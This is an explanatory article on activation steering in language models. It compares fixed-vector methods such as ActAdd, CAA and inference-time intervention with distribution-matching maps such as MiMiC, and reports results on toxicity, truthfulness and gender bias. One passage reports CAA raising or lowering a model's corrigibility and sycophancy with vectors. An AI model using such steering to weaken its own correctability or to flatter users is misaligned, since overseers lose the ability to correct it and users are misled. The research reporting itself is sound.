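# Steering language models by reshaping activation distributions instead of adding a fixed vector

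## How adding a fixed vector works and what it leaves unchanged

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. It leaves the model's trained weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them and prompting changes only the input text. Researchers have used steering to make models write about a chosen topic, to make their output less toxic and to make their answers more truthful. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100 new papers on steering and closely related methods in a single year.

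*From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the standard method as picking a concept, computing a vector that captures the concept's direction inside the model, and adding that vector during generation. The vector is the same whatever the text. A growing family of methods replaces it with a map fitted to whole distributions, which carries the internal states typical of one kind of text onto those typical of another. Whether the added complexity is worthwhile depends on what the fixed vector misses, which we can largely work out with fairly simple mathematics.

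### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so each token has a running total, called the residual stream, that changes from layer to layer. Steering papers usually cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) for this concept. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in many early steering experiments, the residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per token.

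Two kinds of component add to each token's vector. Attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer, bring in information from other tokens. A multilayer perceptron then works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. To steer, one pauses the computation at a chosen layer, changes the activation, and lets the remaining layers run on the changed value. With a fixed vector v, the change is

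h → h + λv

where h is the activation and λ, the strength, is a number that the user sets.

According to Wehner and colleagues, early work on adding vectors to a neural network's activations assumed that concepts correspond to linear directions in activation space. If so, adding a vector in the "positive sentiment" direction makes the text more positive, and subtracting it makes the text less positive.

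### From one pair of prompts to a mean over many

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built their vector from a single pair of prompts and named the method activation addition (ActAdd). To make text more loving, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", padding the shorter prompt if the lengths differed, and subtracted the "Hate" activations at one layer from the "Love" activations. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, starting at the beginning of the prompt. The model originally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

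Adding the vector directly changes only the first few token positions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model whose residual stream is a single number. At layer 6, the words of "I love dogs" have the values 20, 35 and 5. A wedding vector adds 36 to the value for "I", raising it to 56, and leaves the values for "love" and "dogs" unchanged. The final prediction still changes because attention in the later layers carries information from "I" to the words after it.

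In GPT-2-XL, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. It also made the model better at predicting existing sentences about weddings. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, fell to 0.875 of its original value on those sentences and barely changed on unrelated ones (0.994). Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead lowered perplexity about as much on wedding sentences (0.890) but raised it on unrelated ones (1.132). This is decent evidence that ActAdd doesn't just reproduce the effect of a prompt.

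One pair of prompts is a thin basis for a vector, though. "Love" minus a blank prompt failed on the same sentence that "Love" minus "Hate" had turned around, and a weddings vector with a coefficient of 100 produced broken English. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses multiple-choice questions with two options. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. The rest of the prompt is identical, so the subtraction cancels most of what has nothing to do with the behaviour. With N questions, the vector is

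v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer)]

where a(·) is the activation at the answer letter. During generation CAA adds this vector, times a multiplier, at every token after the user's prompt. A negative multiplier suppresses the behaviour.

The experiments covered seven behaviours in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. One was corrigibility, roughly the willingness to let developers correct or change the model. In the larger model, the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with a multiplier of 1 and fell to 0.45 with −1. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, subtracting the vector lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.56, as intended, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60. Panickssery and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and human readers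 both judged free-form text to be worse with large multipliers, so they kept the multipliers small.

The effect also depended on the layer, peaking around layer 13 in the smaller model and layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. A vector taken from layer 13 still worked when added at other layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

### Steering single attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) edited the outputs of individual attention heads before they join the residual stream. They wanted to make the model more truthful, as measured by TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For every head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the head's output whether an answer is true. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. After a search over settings,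 they steered only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, because they thought it best not to change heads unrelated to truth.

Inference-time intervention (ITI) can push the head's output in one of two directions. One is perpendicular to the boundary the probe draws between true and false answers. The other runs from the mean activation of false answers to the mean activation of true ones. In either case, ITI moves the output by a multiple of the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, so the size of the push is proportional to how much each head's activations normally vary.

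Li and colleagues compared the candidate directions, each at its own best strength, on a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model can't score well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. The unsteered model scored 30.5%. A random direction gave 31.2%, the probe's direction 34.8% and the direction between the means 42.3%. So the direction most useful for classifying statements as true or false was a good deal worse than the mean direction at moving the model from false answers to true ones. Part of the gap may arise because the mean direction could be applied at greater strength, though it also disturbed the model more. It raised the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41, while the probe's direction raised it to 2.21.

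However many heads ITI steers, the shifts add up to one constant vector per layer, which doesn't depend on the activation it is added to. Li and colleagues point out that one can write this vector into the model's bias terms, the constants a layer can already add, and save the edited model.

### The difference of means

CAA and the better version of ITI both use the difference of means (DiM). The source is the distribution of activations from texts without the wanted property, and the target is the distribution from texts with it. DiM is the target mean minus the source mean. CAA averages the activation differences between paired texts, but this equals the difference of the means, so pairing only affects which texts are included. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines DiM on two separate, unpaired sets of prompts.

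DiM is exactly right when every source activation differs from its target counterpart by the same vector, because the mean of the differences is then that vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that other constructions often fail to recover it. For instance, the first principal component of the differences is the direction in which they vary most, which may not be the direction they have in common.

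Real activations won't satisfy that condition exactly, but DiM has still worked well. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a network that generates particle-collision data, describes it as the most common way to build a steering vector in language models and as a strong baseline. The paper also notes that DiM accounts only for the average response, so strong responses in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) catalogues many alternatives, including methods that rotate activations, adapt the strength to the input or apply several updates in sequence. A method that reshapes distributions has to outperform DiM to justify its added complexity.

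### What moves and what stays

The source activations form a cloud of points, with the mean at its centre. The covariance is a matrix that records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its diagonal holds the variances, whose square roots are the standard deviations. The cloud also has a finer shape that the mean and covariance don't capture, such as whether it has one lump or two.

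Steering that adds the same vector v to every activation is a mean shift. It preserves the distance between any two activations x and y, since (x + v) − (y + v) = x − y. The covariance also stays the same, because it depends only on where the activations lie relative to their mean, and the mean moves with them. The clusters and tails of the distribution keep their shape too. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) states this as a corollary of its proof that a mean shift is the smallest change that makes the means of two distributions equal.

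All of this holds at the layer where one adds the vector. Later layers are nonlinear, so the activation distributions there can change shape in ways that are hard to predict.

A mean shift is the simplest kind of affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and then adds a vector: x → Wx + b. In a mean shift, W is the identity matrix, so the map only adds b. Other matrices can stretch, squeeze or rotate the cloud of activations. When W is diagonal, the map is coordinate-wise, meaning that it treats each coordinate separately. It can correct the spread of each coordinate but ignores correlations between them. For example, if two coordinates rise together in the source but move in opposite directions in the target, neither a mean shift nor coordinate-wise scaling by positive factors can turn one pattern into the other.

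*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) classifies earlier methods by this scheme. ActAdd, CAA and both versions of ITI have a multiplier of one and differ only in the vector they add. On synthetic data, the mean shift matched the ideal map when source and target had the same spread. When the spreads differed, it over- or undershot, and some points landed where the target distribution has almost none. Rodríguez and colleagues then measured the activations of toxic and non-toxic sentences in Google's Gemma2-2B and found that their standard deviations differ. They worry that later layers will behave badly on activations unlike any that occurred in training. This is plausible, but unequal spreads alone don't establish it.

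Li and colleagues had found a related sign that the difference between true and false spans more than one direction, at least in one head. After training the truthfulness probe on that head, they trained a second probe restricted to a perpendicular direction, and it still beat chance.

### Optimal transport in one dimension

To say how much a mean shift misses, one needs a distance between distributions. Think of the source as a heap of earth and the target as a heap of another shape somewhere else. Many plans would turn the first heap into the second. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, presents optimal transport as the comparison of distributions through how such mass should move. The optimal transport map is the plan with the least average squared movement, and that least average is the squared Wasserstein distance. Singh and colleagues use another name, earth mover's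 distance, for the same quantity. (The general definition also allows a plan to split one point's mass among several destinations, which it must do when, say, three points have to become two.)

In high dimensions the best plan is hard to compute. In one dimension it is easy, as *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains: sort both samples and match the smallest value with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on up. For continuous distributions this means sending each point to the target value at the same quantile, so that the source's 90th percentile goes to the target's 90th percentile. When both distributions are normal, i.e. bell curves, the rule reduces to a formula. Write m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the source, and m′ and s′ for those of the target. Then

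T(x) = m′ + (s′/s)(x − m)

squared Wasserstein distance = (m − m′)² + (s − s′)²

Suppose the source distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The mean shift adds 3 to every value, while the transport map sends each value x to 3 + x/2.

| Source activation | After the mean shift | After the transport map |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 2 |
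| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |

An activation of 4 lies two standard deviations above the source mean. The shift sends it to 7, which is four target standard deviations above the target mean. The transport map sends it to 5, which is only two above, so the activation is as unusual in the target as it was in the source. This difference matters in the tails, where about 1 activation in 44 lies at 7 or beyond after the shift, compared with about 1 in 32,000 in the true target.

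The shift does, however, remove most of the distance between source and target. The squared Wasserstein distance is 3² + 1² = 10, where the first term comes from the difference in means and the second from the difference in spread. Matching the means removes 9 of the 10 units, so reshaping can remove at most 1 more. Reshaping with the transport map also moves activations farther, by an average squared distance of 10 compared with 9 for the shift.

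If the source standard deviation were 4 and the target mean 1 instead, the mean gap would contribute 1 unit and the spread 9, so the shift would remove a tenth of the distance. Dimension matters too, because the contributions of separate coordinates add up. Suppose one coordinate of a GPT-2-XL activation has a mean gap of 3, and all 1,600 coordinates have a gap of 0.1 in standard deviation, with no correlations. The spread then contributes 1,600 × 0.01 = 16 units, against 9 for the mean. The possible gain from reshaping therefore depends on how much of the distance lies in the spread, which will vary with the model, the layer and the property being steered.

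The squared distance between the two clouds of activations is always the squared gap between their means plus the squared distance between the clouds after both are centred at zero. A mean shift removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The distance doesn't measure how much the remaining term affects the text, because it counts every direction in activation space equally, while the layers above may be very sensitive to some directions and barely respond to others.

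### The usual yardsticks

Steering papers report whether the wanted change happened and what else changed. An unwanted change in fluency, knowledge or other behaviour is a side effect.

Perplexity is the usual check on fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the actual tokens of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Papers use perplexity in two ways, and Rodríguez and colleagues report both. They measure the steered model's perplexity on 20,000 fixed sentences from Wikipedia, which shows whether steering has made it worse at predicting ordinary text. They also measure the perplexity of the steered model's output under an unsteered model, Mistral-7B, which shows whether the output reads like normal language. Dull and repetitive writing can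 do well on the second test, so a low value doesn't guarantee quality.

The common test of knowledge is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Rodríguez and colleagues measured accuracy with five solved examples before each question. Panickssery and colleagues cut the questions down to two options and reported the average probability of the right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Their unsteered model scored 0.63, and adding or subtracting the seven vectors gave scores between 0.57 and 0.65. They considered this a minor effect, which is fair for most of the vectors, though 0.57 is almost halfway from the unsteered score to random guessing.

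RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings that language models tend to continue with toxic text. The experimenter samples perhaps 1,000 of them, generates a continuation of each with the steered model, and scores the continuations with a classifier. Rodríguez and colleagues used a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model suited to labelling text, and checked its results with Llama3-8B-instruct. Turner and colleagues used Perspective API, an online scoring service. Toxicity scores from different classifiers are not comparable, and even within one paper they mean little without a measure of fluency such as perplexity. ActAdd lowered the toxicity score of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, but the perplexity of its output rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

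Steering is faithful when the model acts as it would if it had the property without being steered, with no new artefacts. No standard test measures this directly. ITI can fall short of it. As Li and colleagues increased the steering strength, the model answered "I have no comment" more often. This reduced the number of falsehoods, but a model that knew and told the truth would have answered the questions. The combined score for truth and informativeness reflects this particular artefact, rising with strength at first and then falling.

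Steering is controllable when its effect follows the strength setting predictably across tasks, layers and models. Fixed vectors have a poor reputation here, partly because everyone measures strength in different units. Turner and colleagues usually searched coefficients between 3 and 20, ITI worked best at 15 to 20 standard deviations, and CAA used multipliers of 1 or 2 on vectors that its designers had rescaled to a common length. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that such a multiplier has no natural upper limit and is hard to interpret. For a transport map T they instead blend the old activation with the new one:

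(1 − λ)x + λT(x)

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the activation has gone the whole way to its destination.

In the one-dimensional example, the squared distance to the target at strength λ is 10(1 − λ)² for the transport map and 9(1 − λ)² + 1 for the mean shift. The first reaches zero at λ = 1. The second never falls below 1, and at λ = 2 it is back at 10, so doubling the shift leaves the cloud as far from the target as it was without steering. The scale from 0 to 1 also works for a mean shift. Substituting T(x) = x + v into the blending formula gives x + λv, the same rule as before, with λ = 1 now representing the full gap between the means. DiM already has this scale if its vector is not rescaled. Only experiments can show whether the text changes steadily as λ increases, for either kind of map.

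## Matching the mean and covariance with one affine map

In one dimension, the transport map moves the source mean onto the target mean and rescales the spread around it. A full activation has thousands of coordinates, so the map also has to match the correlations between them. Singh and colleagues solved for the affine map x → Wx + b that changes the activations least in two cases, one where the steered activations must match only the target's mean and one where they must also match its covariance.

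### When only the means have to match

Write m and C for the mean and covariance of the source, and m′ and C′ for those of the target. The quantity to minimise is the average squared distance between an activation and its steered version. For any map, this average is the squared length of the average movement plus the variance of the movements around it. Matching the means fixes the average movement at m′ − m, so only the variance can still go down. It reaches zero when every activation moves by the same vector. The best map is therefore

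x → x + (m′ − m)

which is the DiM translation. Singh and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers, and only for affine maps. Splitting the movement into an average and a variance works for any map, though, so even a neural network couldn't match the means with less movement.

Matching the means matters because when two classes of activations have the same mean, no linear classifier can outperform one that always gives the same answer. Singh and colleagues take this result from work on erasing concepts from activations. A nonlinear classifier may still tell the classes apart, because their distributions can differ in shape.

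### Matching the covariances too

An affine map turns the covariance C into WCWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The extra condition is therefore WCWᵀ = C′. If both clouds have some variance in every direction, the map with the least movement is

W = C^(−1/2) (C^(1/2) C′ C^(1/2))^(1/2) C^(−1/2)

b = m′ − Wm

Here C^(1/2) is the matrix square root of C, the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is C, and C^(−1/2) is its inverse. Singh and colleagues call this map MiMiC, short for "minimally modified counterfactuals". In one dimension the formula reduces to W = s′/s, the ratio of standard deviations.

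One can check the condition by substitution. Write M for the middle factor, (C^(1/2) C′ C^(1/2))^(1/2). Since W is symmetric,

WCW = C^(−1/2) M C^(−1/2) C C^(−1/2) M C^(−1/2) = C^(−1/2) M² C^(−1/2) = C′

It remains to see why this W moves the activations least. For any W that satisfies the condition, the average squared movement is

|m′ − m|² + tr C + tr C′ − 2 tr(WC)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W. The trace of WC adds up, coordinate by coordinate, the covariance between the old value and the new one. So the best map keeps the new activations as closely in step with the old ones as the condition allows, and the MiMiC matrix achieves the maximum.

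Singh and colleagues remark at the end of their proof that the constraints alone determine W, which would make the objective irrelevant. The remark is mistaken, because many other matrices also turn C into C′, but the error doesn't affect the formula. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) correctly states that the MiMiC matrix is the only positive definite matrix that turns C into C′.

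The formula is also older than steering. Singh and colleagues point to a 1984 theorem by Knott and Smith, in which the same map is the optimal transport map between two Gaussian distributions, the many-dimensional version of bell curves. A Gaussian has no shape beyond its mean and covariance, so matching these two matches everything. The distance between two Gaussians is then the movement that MiMiC requires:

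squared Wasserstein distance = |m′ − m|² + (tr C + tr C′ − 2 tr M)

The part in brackets is the Bures term, a squared distance between covariances. In one dimension it is (s − s′)². When the two covariances are equal, the term is zero and the optimal transport map between the Gaussians is the translation that DiM applies.

Real activations aren't Gaussian, so even after MiMiC matches their mean and covariance to the target's, their clusters and tails can still differ. *Affine Transport for Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation* (2021), which applies the same map to robotics, shows that it is still the exact optimal transport map if the target is an affine transformation of the source with a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning the matrix stretches or squeezes along perpendicular axes without reversing any of them.

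### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a source and a target both have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The coordinates are uncorrelated in the source but have a correlation of 0.8 in the target, so the source cloud is round and the target cloud is an ellipse along the diagonal. Neither a mean shift nor a coordinate-wise map changes the source, because the means and standard deviations already match.

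Because C is the identity, W is simply the square root of C′. The target has variance 1.8 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). Taking square roots, W stretches the cloud by a factor of 1.342 along the first direction and squeezes it by a factor of 0.447 along the second:

W = [[0.894, 0.447], [0.447, 0.894]]

Multiplying W by itself gives 0.894² + 0.447² = 1 on the diagonal and 2 × 0.894 × 0.447 = 0.8 off the diagonal, as required.

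| Source activation | After a mean shift or coordinate-wise scaling | After MiMiC |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.34, 1.34) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.79, 0.89) |
| (2, −2) | (2, −2) | (0.89, −0.89) |

The activation (2, −2) lies 2.8 standard deviations from the centre of the source distribution. If it were not moved, it would lie 6.3 standard deviations from the centre of the target distribution, where there are practically no activations. MiMiC moves it to a point 2.8 standard deviations from the target's centre.

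The Bures term is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.789 = 0.42. For a GPT-2-XL activation made up of 800 independent pairs like this one, it would be 338, even though each coordinate has the same mean and standard deviation in source and target.

The example also shows that more than one matrix satisfies the constraints. Keeping the first coordinate, x, and replacing the second, y, with 0.8x + 0.6y gives the same variances of 1 and correlation of 0.8, but the average squared movement is 0.80, almost twice that of MiMiC.

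No linear classifier can separate these two clouds. But if they are Gaussian, guessing "target" whenever the two coordinates have the same sign is right about 65% of the time. A language model's nonlinear layers could in principle use such differences.

The matrix also makes it riskier to set the strength too high. With the blend (1 − λ)x + λWx, the factor along (1, −1) falls from 1 at λ = 0 to 0.447 at λ = 1. It reaches zero at about λ = 1.8, where the cloud collapses onto a line, and then becomes negative, which flips the activations along that direction. A mean shift does not collapse the cloud at any strength.

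### Deciding which activations to steer

Both results concern maps that change source activations and leave target activations alone. During generation, activations come without labels, so the user needs a rule for deciding which ones to change. When editing representations of biographies, Singh and colleagues used a neural network with 128 hidden units, which predicted the person's gender with 96.8% accuracy. For toxicity, they steered an activation if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. They report that this simpler rule worked better for controlling generation than a classifier did.

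The rule leaves toxic activations that lie on the non-toxic side of the boundary unchanged, so the steered distribution no longer has exactly the target's mean and covariance. Two nearly identical activations on either side of the boundary can also end up far apart, because one moves and the other doesn't. Under this rule, even the mean-matching version is not strictly a mean shift, because it moves only some activations.

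Mistakenly transforming target activations matters more for MiMiC than for DiM. DiM's translation moves them too far but preserves the shape of their distribution, while MiMiC's matrix also changes that shape. In the two-dimensional example, applying W to activations that already follow the target distribution raises their correlation from 0.8 to 0.98 and their variances from 1 to 1.64.

### Estimating a covariance with thousands of dimensions

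The mean of a 4,096-dimensional activation has 4,096 entries, and the covariance has about 8.4 million distinct ones. If there are no more samples than dimensions, the estimated covariance has zero variance in some directions, so C^(−1/2) doesn't exist and the formula can't be applied as it stands.

Jiang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, met this problem with a different steering method that also needs a covariance. They worked with Llama3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and had fewer than ten samples for each TruthfulQA question. They assumed that all questions share one covariance, pooled the data, and still had to allow for an estimate S that might not be invertible. Their remedy was shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with its own diagonal:

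βS + (1 − β) diag(S)

where β lies between 0 and 1. Used in MiMiC for both source and target, this would give a scale of compromises. At β = 1 one has the full map, and at β = 0 all correlations are gone and the map is coordinate-wise.

With more samples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix is invertible but can still be inaccurate. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) fitted MiMiC to 15,000 pairs of biographies, using LLaMA3-8b, which also has 4,096 dimensions, as one of the models. If the data were Gaussian with a true variance of 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that variances estimated from 15,000 samples would range from about 0.23 to 2.3. Two samples of that size from the same distribution would therefore give a W that isn't the identity, and MiMiC would reshape the activations to fit noise.

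Singh and colleagues reduced their Llama2-7b vectors to 768 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The covariance matrix then has about 295,000 distinct entries to estimate. The reduced vectors were convenient for training a classifier, but steering a running model requires passing a full activation to the next layer, so someone doing that would have to decide how to handle the discarded directions. Abdullaev and colleagues, who steer with clusters of activations, left full covariances out of their practical method because large, noisy ones can be computationally demanding and numerically unstable.

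Running the map takes little compute by comparison. At 4,096 dimensions, it adds about 17 million multiplications per steered token, or 0.2% of the roughly 8 billion that an 8-billion-parameter model already performs.

### Gender in biographies and dialect in tweets

Singh and colleagues first experimented with classification rather than text generation. They took short biographies from the web, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions, and used a language model to compute one vector per biography. They then steered the male vectors towards the female ones and trained a linear classifier to predict the profession. For each profession, the gap in true positive rates is the difference between the share of men and the share of women in it whom the classifier labels correctly. They summarised these gaps by their root mean square, which would be zero if the rates were equal in every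 profession.

| Model | Gap: unsteered | Gap: means matched | Gap: means and covariances matched | Accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.799, 0.797, 0.785 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 0.676, 0.670, 0.660 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 0.786, 0.797, 0.783 |

For BERT and Llama2, matching the means alone barely reduced the gap, but matching the covariances as well cut it by about 40%. Matching both lowered accuracy by around one percentage point compared with matching the means alone. LEACE, which erases a concept instead of steering towards one, did about as well as matching the means.

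A likely reason is that the overall means can be equal without being equal within each profession. The means for male and female nurses can still differ after the shift if opposite differences in other professions cancel this out. Matching the covariances removes some of these differences, because the vectors vary partly by profession.

Singh and colleagues also looked at bias by neighbours, the tendency of a vector's nearest neighbours to share its gender. They define the expected bias as the difference between the average squared distance from one source vector to another and the average squared distance from a source vector to a target vector. They prove that MiMiC reduces it to zero for any distributions. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, once the means agree, the expected bias equals the difference between the total variances, |tr C − tr C′|, so a coordinate-wise map that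 matches each variance also removes it. In the two-dimensional example, the expected bias is zero before any steering, even though the two clouds clearly differ.

After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, as expected by chance, since 52% of the biographies describe men. Matching only the means had a weaker effect.

MiMiC's advantage didn't carry over to a second dataset, which contained tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. The classifier predicted sentiment, and Singh and colleagues varied how strongly sentiment correlated with dialect. The mean shift left a smaller gap than MiMiC in seven of the ten settings. In the most skewed setting, where 95% of the positive tweets were in African-American English, the mean shift reduced the gap from 0.193 to 0.069, and MiMiC reduced it to 0.086. Both maps lowered accuracy from 0.907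 to 0.647, presumably because the unsteered classifier had relied heavily on dialect.

### Less toxic text from GPT-2

The generation experiment used GPT-2 large. Singh and colleagues fitted both maps to the last-token activations of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They then gave the model 10,000 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, and scored them with Perspective API. Toxicity probability is the proportion of continuations that score above 0.5, the threshold for being classified as toxic. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among each opening's 25 continuations, averaged across openings. The table gives the perplexity of the output under the larger GPT-2 XL and the perplexity of the steered model on Wikipedia text (WikiText).

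| Steering | Activations steered | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Output perplexity | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.25 | 0.39 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Means | near the toxic mean | 0.16 | 0.33 | 28.0 | 22.72 |
| Means and covariances | near the toxic mean | 0.09 | 0.29 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Means | all | 0.11 | 0.28 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| Means and covariances | all | 0.03 | 0.17 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

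With the selection rule, MiMiC removed considerably more toxicity than the mean shift did, but the text became less fluent. It also became slightly more repetitive. The ratio of distinct words to tokens fell from 0.58 to 0.54, whereas the mean shift left it unchanged.

The mean shift lowered the toxicity probability by 9 percentage points and raised perplexity by 3.3, or 0.37 per point. MiMiC lowered it by 16 points and raised perplexity by 6.0, or 0.38 per point. These ratios are almost identical, as one would expect if MiMiC merely acted like a stronger mean shift. A fair comparison would strengthen the mean shift until it removed as much toxicity as MiMiC, and then compare fluency. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) compares steering methods in this way, but Singh and colleagues ran each map only at full strength.

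The closest comparison in the data to a test of a larger mean shift is between the mean shift applied to every activation and MiMiC applied selectively. MiMiC has lower toxicity probability (0.09 against 0.11) and output perplexity (30.7 against 32.4), while the mean shift is marginally better on expected maximum toxicity (0.28 against 0.29) and on WikiText (23.65 against 24.2). This looks like a small advantage for MiMiC at best, and the comparison is imperfect because the mean shift steers more activations rather than moving the same ones farther.

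Without the selection rule, MiMiC reaches the lowest toxicity of all, as the last row of the table shows, but WikiText perplexity more than doubles. The mean shift raises it only from 22.6 to 23.65. This fits the expectation that a matrix does more damage than a translation when it acts on activations that needed no steering. Singh and colleagues left this version out of their main results for that reason.

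The experiment is also limited as evidence about steering in general because it edits GPT-2's last hidden state, from which a single matrix multiplication computes a score for every possible next token. If the edit follows the final normalisation, a mean shift adds a fixed amount to each token's score whenever it is applied. It lowers a swear word's score by the same amount in every context, much as a list of discouraged words would. MiMiC can make the adjustment depend on the context, which may explain part of its advantage. No layers follow the edit, so unusual activations produced by either map can't disrupt the rest of the network, as they might after an edit at an earlier layer.

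Other methods did better at the time. DExperts, which adjusts the model's predictions using additional fine-tuned models, reached a toxicity probability of 0.02 at a perplexity of 27.15. MiMiC performed about as well as further training on non-toxic text (0.09 at 30.27), without training the model. Singh and colleagues suggest that their maps may have performed worse because they fitted them to last tokens but applied them at every step.

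### Later tests in generated text

Ravfogel and colleagues tested MiMiC at layer 16 of GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, using a map from male to female biographies. They wanted to see how steering affects text unrelated to gender. Two random samples would differ even without steering, so they separated the model's token scores from the random noise used in sampling. They then inferred noise values consistent with a sentence the unsteered model had written and reused them in the steered model. Any difference between the two sentences is then due to steering.

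They did this for 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The gender steering changed many of them, though an ideal intervention would have left them almost untouched. MEMIT, which edits a single fact in a model's weights, was the most precise method tested and changed 10–15% of the text. Small differences in token choice accumulate because each token influences all later ones. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't include a plain mean shift for gender, so we can't separate the effect of the matrix from that of the translation.

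*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) uses MiMiC for gender steering in GPT-2-XL and notes that the intervention can also change a person's profession because of biases in the model and the training data. If men and women in the training biographies have different professions, their activation distributions will reflect that difference, and a map that reproduces the target distribution will reproduce it too. A DiM vector has the same flaw, since the professions also affect the means. Matching the distributions more exactly can't fix this, but using training texts that differ only in gender would.

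Two other studies edited a text's embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole text, and used a second model to turn the result back into words. This shows what the map changes, although it isn't steering during generation. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) applied MiMiC to biographies and asked people to judge the results. Readers took 86% of the subjects to be women after male-to-female steering, compared with 10% for the original texts. Steering in the other direction raised the share taken to be men from 3% to 82%. Perplexity hardly changed (18.29, against 18.17 for texts decoded without steering), but readers found the female-to-male texts significantly less readable than the originals.

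Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, made the comparison missing from the other two papers by applying a mean shift and a full-covariance transport map to the same 628 short biographies. Gendered words such as "he" and "her" matched the new gender 46% of the time after the mean shift and 65% after the transport map. BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, was almost the same for both (61.0 and 60.5) when the outputs were compared with reference texts in which simple rules had swapped the gendered words. So the covariance map changed more of the gendered words with practically the same amount of other change to the text, which is the best evidence in its favour so far. It was still far from reliable. For example, one decoded biography began "He received her BA in Mathematics Education".

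Saillenfest tested the mean shift at only one strength, so a larger multiple might have switched as many words. His method matches the distributions more closely with a series of nonlinear steps. It switched 85% of the gendered words, but overlap fell to 32.9. An affine approximation of that method switched 92%, with an overlap of 31.2. An affine map can therefore switch far more words than the Gaussian transport map does, but the resulting text differs much more from the original.

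Saillenfest also added the edited vectors to the training data to make classifiers fairer, and the results followed a pattern similar to that in Singh and colleagues' experiments. On biographies, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.171 to 0.136 with the mean shift and to 0.099 with the covariance map, while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 73.9% and 73.3%, respectively. On tweets labelled by race, the same two methods reduced the gap only from 0.155 to 0.154 and 0.144, while the nonlinear method reduced it to between 0.109 and 0.114. Much of the relevant difference in that dataset therefore seems to lie in features of the distributions that the mean and covariance don't capture.

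## Transporting each coordinate separately: Activation Transport

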